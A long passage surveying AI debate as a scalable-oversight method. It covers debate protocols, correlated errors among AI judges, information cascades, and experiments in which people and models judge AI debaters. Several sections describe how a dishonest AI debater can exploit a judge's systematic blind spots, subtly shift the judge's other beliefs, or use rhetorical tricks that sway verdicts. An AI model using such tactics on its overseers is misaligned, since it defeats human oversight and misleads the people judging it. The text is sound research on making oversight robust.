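The newer protocol also handles arguments that involve random events, which the 2018 proposal could not. In such arguments, a liar can report a series of flukes that are each believable alone but together produce an absurd result. To prevent this, the protocol has Alice state only the probability of each event. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine what happens, so neither debater controls the outcome. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated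 samples.

This protocol assumes that the complete argument is short enough to write out, and that small errors in the probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. The protocol's constants, given in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imply that the judge would need tens of millions of samples to settle one disputed step in a computation whose sensitivity constant is 1. Constants in proofs are often far larger than practice requires, but if the disputed step is a human judgment, even a thousand independent answers would be hard to collect.

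Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, still splits a claim into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, splits her claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there until it reaches a question a person can judge. She scores only if she is right about the direction of his error.

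Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. Bob wins if neither side can find a flaw in the other's position, so Alice is no longer rewarded for hiding a flaw from both of them.

The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. Alice can count on winning only if she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

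Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. The ledger is also unstable in this sense, because one wrong entry makes the total wrong. Each split has a ρ of 2, which multiplies to 1,024 over ten splits, so the method saves nothing over checking every entry.

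Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For mathematical claims, they suggest having debaters supply computer-checked proofs, which would give an external check on the arguments that debate handles worst. They corrected their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Increasing the number of parts in each split from two to ten multiplies the bound on Bob's work by about 80 million, so the theory applies only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

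### Checking a random part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a part at random and continue the debate there. He doesn't need to know which part is false.

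In their example, Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact no majority does. As with the drug studies, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so checking one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would erase the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule out an error, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

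When each paper's reliability is also in dispute, the debate adds another level. With three such levels, Bob catches a lie on average at least once in 64 debates, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching a liar. If each claim has 99 parts, he would have to check nearly a million items to verify everything directly.

This protocol, unlike prover-estimator debate, makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions. Stronger methods exist, and some let a single adviser prove any PSPACE claim to a judge who asks random questions. But those methods rely on the inner workings of the judge's procedure, and nobody can inspect human judgment that way.

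The guarantee also assumes that the human judge is always right about the final question. If the judge makes a random mistake 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of those 190 debates, and one loss is enough to label her a liar. Having several people answer each final question would remove most of these random errors, but bias is harder to remove.

### When the judge has a blind spot

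Suppose the judge of the ledger always misreads 57 as 51 and reads every other number correctly. Alice finds an entry of 57, says it is 51, and gives a total that is 6 too low. Bob leads the debate to that entry, but the judge reads it as 51 and rules for Alice. The judge's accuracy on a random entry could be above 99%, but Alice chooses where to put the error, so she can win whenever the ledger contains a 57.

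In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument about human judges in general: debaters can steer an argument toward whatever a judge gets systematically wrong. Experiments suggest that judges have such weaknesses. In one, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

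His partial remedy is a jury. If five jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But a debater may find a point on which 60% of people are wrong. A majority of five jurors drawn at random is then wrong 68% of the time, so a jury makes a shared bias more harmful than a single juror would. This is a reason to choose jurors who are likely to make different mistakes, rather than just more jurors. Carro and colleagues have begun to compare diverse juries with uniform ones.

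Finding AI jurors who make different mistakes appears to be difficult. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that errors overlap so much that a panel of nine language models is equivalent to about two independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent when they all received the same instructions. Human jurors may differ more from one another, but training a debater against thousands of them would reward it for finding the mistakes they share.

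*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that outline and offers only partial remedies.

### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debater may influence a judge's other beliefs even when the judge reaches the right verdict. For example, someone arguing correctly that a bridge is safe could cite only one company's inspections and leave the judge with an inflated opinion of that company. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyzes this possibility in the doubly-efficient protocol, where the judge has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities. A debater can therefore adjust each one slightly without losing. Each adjustment conveys very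 little about an unrelated matter, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

As a defense, the paper proposes having the opponent look for errors that consistently lean the same way over several rounds. This limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more work. The analysis measures how much information the debate carries, not whether a human judge would notice that information or be misled by it. But it shows that a judge's accuracy on the question under debate can't capture every effect the debate had on the judge's beliefs.

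### Which premises an experiment could test

No experiment can refute the theorems, but experiments can test whether their premises hold for real judges, debaters and questions.

| Premise | Concerns | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| People answer the final, small question correctly | Judge | Ask people such questions where the answer is known |
| Jurors make different mistakes | Judge | Count how often the same jurors are wrong together |
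| The honest debater can find a flaw, or estimate where it might be | Debaters | Plant a flaw in a long argument and see whether an opponent finds it |
| Training leads to nearly perfect play | Debaters | Train debaters and check whether honest ones keep winning |
| The question splits into parts that people can judge | Question | Have experts try to split real questions |
| The conclusion survives a few wrong parts | Question | Change some parts and see whether the conclusion changes |

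*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* bears on the premises about judges and debaters. It tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from a single round of criticism. In the theory, most of debate's power comes from long exchanges that narrow a dispute step by step, and this experiment provides no evidence for that claim.

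Irving and colleagues suggested testing whether longer debates work by asking judges for their opinion after every statement. If each new statement still changes the judges' minds at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

The premise about training is the hardest to test because it concerns systems more capable than today's. Honest debaters might beat current dishonest debaters but lose to better ones. Tests of judges are similarly limited because experimenters can only check for the blind spots they think of, and a system trained on millions of verdicts may find others.

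## Models of group opinion: when errors cancel and when they spread

The theory of judged debate mostly concerns a single judge. Most people form opinions among others who are also making up their minds, so one person's error can cancel another's or spread to other people. The oldest model of group opinion involves no discussion.

### How voting amplifies individual judgment

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority picks the right one of two answers. If seven people vote, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 71% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right only 29% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

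When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of people choose it and the other 60% spread evenly over six wrong answers, it leads each of them by four to one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes this effect in language models solving open-ended problems, where there are many ways to be wrong. The effect disappears if most of those who are wrong make the same mistake.

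### Shared errors

Condorcet's result depends on voters judging independently. Suppose that half the time the seven voters judge for themselves, and half the time they all copy one source that is also right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 71% of the time when they judge for themselves and 60% of the time when they copy, or about 66% overall. Copying reduces accuracy more in larger groups. However many people vote, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, because when everyone copies, the group is only as accurate as its source.

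If *N* voters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if the voters are always wrong together), a standard formula puts the effective number of independent voters at *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). In the copying example *ρ* is 0.5, so seven voters are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that number above two.

The errors of the nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Human annotators appeared to be about twice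 as independent, but the researchers defined the right answer as the one most annotators chose, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

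People who consult the same few AI models may come to share those models' errors. This can help each person while harming the group. Suppose people who are right 60% of the time start copying a model that is right 90% of the time. A group of seven improves from 71% to 90%, but a group of 101 falls from 98% to 90%, and its members are now unanimous even when they are wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence that trading in companies that are hard to assess became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with traders relying on common models.

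### Information cascades

People can also come to share an error by watching each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

Suppose farmers choose, one after another, between two kinds of seed. Each has run a trial that identifies the better seed 70% of the time. They can see what earlier farmers chose, but not their trial results.

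1. The first farmer follows her own trial.
2. The second farmer can infer the first trial's result from the first farmer's choice. If his own trial agrees, he chooses the same seed. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that he follows his own trial.
3. If the first two chose differently, their evidence cancels out, and the third farmer is in the same position as the first. If they chose the same seed, their two trials outweigh her one, so she copies them whatever her own trial showed.
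4. The fourth farmer knows that the third would have copied anyway, so her choice tells him nothing new. He also faces two trials against one and copies, as does everyone after him.

The first two farmers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases, the process starts again with the next pair. About 16% of cascades therefore settle on the wrong seed (0.09/(0.09 + 0.49)). In the 1992 model, undecided people toss a coin instead, and this share rises to about 25% because their choices reveal less of what they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) observes that an overconfident person who sticks to their own evidence can therefore help everyone who comes later.

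A farmer deciding alone would be right 70% of the time, and a thousand farmers choosing in sequence are right about 84% of the time, so copying helps. But the thousand do no better than a majority vote of five farmers who can't see each other's choices, because once farmers start copying, the results of their own trials no longer affect anyone's decision.

A slightly better-informed first speaker makes this worse. Suppose an AI system that everyone knows to be right 72% of the time announces its choice first. The second farmer's 70% trial can't outweigh the AI's choice, so he copies it, and so does everyone else. The group's accuracy falls from 84% to 72%, even though the AI is its most accurate member. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this kind of influence. An AI adviser could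 likewise give its opinion last.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on the evidence of only a few people. In the 1992 model, with signals that are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are correct. The share rises to 98% if, on average, ten independent pieces of evidence become public over a thousand decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where farmers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. About 60% were growing it by 1947, but only 3% were two years later, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

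The farmers go wrong because they see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. According to the 2021 review, if they could see each other's trial results, they would eventually settle on the right seed. This is a good reason to expect discussion to work better than imitation, since people can explain their beliefs when they argue. But listeners have to notice when ten people are repeating the same piece of evidence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that AI systems can also set off cascades among themselves.

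### When discussion leaves accuracy unchanged

Discussion may add nothing if people respond only to how many others hold each view. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models AI agents that answer a question, see each other's answers, and then answer again.

Their model works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five agents has an urn containing six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, and draws its answer at random. Each agent then adds a ball to its urn for every answer given, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 47% if only one is, but the gains and losses balance on average. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

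The proof covers identical agents that all see each other's answers and update only by counting them. Under those conditions, discussion can change many minds without making the average agent more accurate. It can also lose the accuracy gained by voting. Suppose seven people are each right 60% of the time and keep adopting the answer of a randomly chosen member until they all agree. Their final answer will be right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for an immediate majority vote.

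Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, voting without discussion averaged 76.9% accuracy, and the different forms of debate averaged between 65.5% and 73.8%. Arithmetic accounted for much of the difference. On questions about medicine and common sense, most forms of debate did slightly better than voting. The average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat on most sets, as the martingale model predicts, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds of debate, which the model can't explain.

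The balance breaks if right answers get more influence than their numbers alone would give them. When Choi and colleagues locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This required knowing the answers in advance, so it shows what a perfect external check could achieve. A more practical rule, which had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, improved debate but did no better than a simple vote.

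New evidence can also break the balance, because it adds something to the urn that didn't come from the agents' existing beliefs. A truth advantage can break it too. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents' own assessments of the arguments lean toward the truth, and it trains models to assess arguments this way.

A third possibility is to give better reasoners more weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that accuracy rises on average if agents weight answers by confidence and the more confident answers are more often right. If confident agents are more often wrong, the same weighting spreads their errors. The researchers trained models to report their confidence accurately and to take account of other agents' confidence. They also started each debate with a more varied set of answers, chosen from ten candidates.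 With Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the five starting answers was right 91% of the time, up from 79% without the added variety. But on school mathematics and graduate-level science, the two changes together raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points over voting, and the group often failed to recognize a right answer among those it started with.

### Why groups can outperform their members

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a reason to expect more from human discussion. Their argumentative theory of reasoning, published in 2011, holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and evaluate their arguments. This would explain why people easily find support for their own beliefs but are much more critical of what others tell them. Someone reasoning alone rarely meets an objection, but in a group whose members disagree, others criticize each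 person's one-sided arguments.

Zhu and colleagues trace the hope behind debate among AI agents to this theory and to a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil. The experiment used a well-known logic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must decide which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

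Of students working alone, 9% solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If five people each have a 9% chance of being right, a majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Even if every group with at least one member who could solve it alone had adopted that member's answer, only about 40% of groups would have succeeded. Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

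The puzzle is hard to solve, but the answer is easy to recognize once someone explains it. Few political or medical disputes are like this. A forecast about next year's inflation can't be checked during the discussion, and a wrong forecast may come with as good an explanation as a correct one. The theory also predicts that groups whose members already agree will do badly, because they will keep giving each other supporting arguments and nobody will have a reason to look for flaws.

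### What separates correction from groupthink

A small extension of the earlier model of correction and corruption shows how these results fit together. As before, let *a* be the share of people who hold the right answer. In each round, everyone listens to one randomly chosen member. A speaker who is right persuades a listener who is wrong with probability *s*, and a speaker who is wrong persuades a listener who is right with probability *t*. The correction rate is then *sa*, the corruption rate is *t*(1 − *a*), and accuracy changes in each round by

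*a*(1 − *a*)(*s* − *t*).

If *s* equals *t*, accuracy stays the same on average, as in the martingale result. If *s* is larger, accuracy in a large group rises from any starting point above zero. This is more hopeful than the result of the earlier model, which did not account for how rare the opposing view was. In this model, people in a well-informed group have some protection from error because they seldom meet anyone who is wrong, but a chatbot that always takes the opposite side removes that protection.

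Now suppose that in a fraction *m* of cases people ignore the arguments and adopt the majority view among three randomly chosen members. This is conformity, and it adds a term that favors whichever answer is already ahead. The change in accuracy becomes

*a*(1 − *a*)[(1 − *m*)(*s* − *t*) + *m*(2*a* − 1)].

The group now has a tipping point. A large group moves toward the truth if the share of people who are right starts above that point, and toward the error if the share starts below it, even though the true argument is still more persuasive.

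| Conformity (*m*) | Tipping point when *s* − *t* = 0.2 | Tipping point when *s* − *t* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | None |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 47.5% | 42.5% |

When there is little conformity, a right answer held by just over a tenth of the group at the start can win with only a modest truth advantage. Strong conformity raises the required share to nearly half, and making the truth easier to recognize then helps much less. This is groupthink, where a minority has the better argument but too few people respond to arguments. Conformity can also help, because it speeds up agreement on the right answer when the share who start with that answer is above the tipping point.

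Groups can therefore improve their chances by collecting answers privately before discussion, hiding running totals, and using external checks where they exist. They also need at least one member who has the right answer or can work it out. If everyone has asked the same AI model and accepted the same wrong answer, *a* is zero, and the group will stay wrong until someone brings in new evidence or works out a different answer.

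## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

The effect of discussion on a group depends on how much more persuasive true arguments are than false ones. Experiments with human judges measure this difference directly. Researchers choose a question with a known answer, assign one debater to each side, and count how often the judges pick the correct answer.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

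In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people read debates of one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, these debates didn't make people more accurate.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported that debate helped judges answer questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge hadn't. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debaters were people, though, most of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for future AI systems. When GPT-4 took their place, debate did no better than consultancy.

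Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between AI models helped people answer questions about stories they had not read. They had the model draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the whole story get about 89% on hard questions of this kind.

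In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but they became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

Hiding the text from the judge makes debate look better than it might elsewhere. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and one debater says sabotage while the other says the ship had run out of fuel. If the story mentions an empty fuel gauge, the honest debater can quote that line, and the judge knows the quotation is real. A consultant arguing for sabotage with no opponent would leave it out. In the consultancies with human advisers, 52% of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The opponent may therefore help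 mainly by supplying missing facts, and the marked quotations let the judge verify some of them without relying on either debater.

Judges' initial accuracy also matters. Judges who haven't read the story can't guess its plot, so they start near 50%. From there, accuracy rises as long as judges are even slightly more likely to change a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse.

Some real supervision resembles the hidden-text experiments, such as when an AI system has read a million lines of code and its supervisor hasn't. But a supervisor may also have all the evidence and be unable to follow the reasoning, in which case the opposing debater has no hidden text to quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in mathematics, programming and logic than in hidden-text tasks. Carro and colleagues report that when no text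 is hidden, AI judges who read a debate don't consistently outperform AI judges who just answer the question.

### Judges who already have a view

People usually have an opinion on a public controversy before they hear a debate about it. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks filter germs less well than surgical ones. In each debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it, both citing scientific sources. The judge could question either copy over three rounds. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, with GPT-4o also serving as the consultant.

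Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Among judges with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy by 7 points and consultancy lowered it by more than 7, so only about half of debate's 15-point lead in this group came from improvement. Skeptical judges improved by 7 points after debate and 5 after consultancy. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if the formats were equally good).

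In consultancy, judges whom the consultant contradicted were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, but their accuracy still fell from 63% to 59%. They corrected 75% of their wrong answers and abandoned 51% of their right ones. Because they started with 140 right answers and only 83 wrong ones, they gained 62 right answers and lost 71. In a debate, by contrast, a judge who starts with the right answer always hears someone defend it.

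Judges abandoned a smaller share of their right answers after a debate than after a consultancy, whether their initial confidence was low or high. When it was below 40%, they abandoned 12% after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. When it was above 70%, they abandoned 13% and 27%, respectively. The two formats didn't differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers.

Debate also improved calibration, but judges' confidence was still not a good guide to their accuracy. They were overconfident after both formats, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. If they had reported 70% confidence every time, their Brier score after debate would have been about 0.21, better than the 0.231 they achieved.

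The study is a weaker test of prior belief than its design suggests. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and skeptical judges 62%, so general doubts about the scientific consensus rarely led people to the wrong answer on these claims. People whose beliefs point firmly to a wrong answer might respond differently.

### Debate and consultancy on unfamiliar science

In a paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a general belief would often mislead people. The questions covered 10 scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers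 kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered this question correctly and incorrectly.

Participants then chose between two specific statements. The first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The second was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated the statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session.

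| What participants did | Number | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6%* | |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
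| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5%* | |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3%* | |

An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the second row, participants answered different questions before and after the debate, so the researchers compared the final figure with chance rather than with the initial figure.

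The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, partly because more of its members had wrong general beliefs, so it had more errors to correct. The two groups' final accuracies, 53 of 92 and 39 of 80, are not significantly different in a simple comparison (*p* ≈ 0.25). The groups differ more clearly in how their answers changed, with a net gain of 15 right answers in the debate group and a net loss of 2 in the consultancy group. The presence of an opponent was not the only difference between the groups, because the consultancy group also asked questions while the debate group only read.

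Combining the three groups who read a debate and then answered the same question again gives a better estimate, that debate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points rather than 16. The percentages imply that 157 of these 324 people (48%) were right beforehand and 190 (59%) were right afterward. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one, an imbalance that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

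People's general beliefs still influenced their answers after they read the debate. In the 92-person group, those with a wrong general belief went from 20% right to 44%, so they still chose the false statement more often than the true one. Those with a right general belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The 58.4% in the second row of the table isn't significantly above chance. It is nearly the same as the 57.6% in the first row, but the true difference could be more than 13 points in either direction.

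### Voting and discussion after a debate

The researchers formed the groups of three afterward from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted, so the members did not influence one another. If each member is right 58.6% of the time, as in the combined sample, Condorcet's formula gives a majority of three a 62.8% chance of being right. The observed figure was 62.5%.

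The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is less certain. Weighting raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, but that is a difference of only two groups out of 72. People who were more confident after the debate were right more often, which gives weighting some independent support. Among those who reported confidence of at least 75 on the 100-point scale, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis.

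Discussion added nothing to what people had gained from the debate. In the human groups, which talked for 3 to 10 minutes, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Group members had all read the same debate and had little new evidence to share, so the experiment didn't test discussion among people who know different things. Participants who talked with two AI models improved by 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

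### AI systems as judges

If AI systems could judge them reliably, developers could run far more debates than people have time to read. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
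| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate was more likely to turn a right answer wrong than to correct an error. The small models at the bottom of the table favored whichever argument they read first. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when it came second. Consultancy was no safer than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

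To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%). Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed overall, because it moved slightly toward whichever belief the researchers had given it. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

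Rahman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge. When they gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Without this information, it was right 69.8% of the time.

Carro and colleagues then assembled panels of three or seven AI judges, which read a debate, answered, discussed it, and answered again. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%, and group accuracy fell significantly, from 49% to 44%. The judges were conforming, since those in the minority gave way far more often whether or not they were right.

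In panels of identical models, models in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite was true in panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
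| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues read the pattern in identical panels as a sign that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones, but the evidence is thin. In the three-judge panels, the difference between right and wrong minorities wasn't statistically significant. The judges with wrong answers were mostly models the researchers had told to believe something false, so their answers may have reflected that instruction rather than the arguments.

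The effect of mixing models is better established, at least in larger panels. With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58% to 64% and lowered the accuracy of identical panels from 51% to 48%. This reversal was statistically significant, although the drop in identical panels alone could be due to chance. With three judges, the reversal wasn't statistically significant.

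It isn't clear why mixing helped. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so either kind of variety could be responsible. The mixed panels were more accurate even before the debate, because some members didn't fully adopt the false belief they had been told to hold. Discussion may therefore have helped because these panels had more knowledge to share. Adding judges had less effect than mixing them, since increasing the number from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy in any format.

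### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

In all these experiments, both debaters had the same instructions apart from the answer they had to defend. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one debater also uses a rhetorical trick. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had AI debaters accuse two suspects, the real culprit and an innocent rival. The judges read only the debate. For each story the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in total. In an altered debate, one side used one of four techniques:

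- **Anchoring:** returning to an early fact as the standard for judging everything that follows.
- **Fallacies:** flawed reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent or pretending there are only two possibilities.
- **Jargon:** describing ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Length:** making a longer case, with an additional reason and the facts to support it.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named a culprit. The techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself, so there is good evidence only that the techniques worked as a group.

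Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of the effect of techniques that had already influenced an AI judge, and an untested technique would probably have a smaller effect. The estimate for tested techniques may be more relevant to supervision, because a debater that learns from verdicts would also keep the techniques that work and discard the rest.

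The figure also combines two different results. In the plain debates, 71% of participants sided with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a technique and 50% when the second speaker did. All of the visible effect came from debates in which the second speaker used the technique. Only 72 people read a plain debate, so the 71% is uncertain, but the study gives little reason to think that the techniques help both speakers equally.

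The longer arguments included another relevant reason, and a judge can reasonably give weight to more evidence. The 11-point estimate for length may therefore partly reflect sensible judgment rather than error.

Participants were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so those two may have been harder. Four stories are too few to separate the two explanations.

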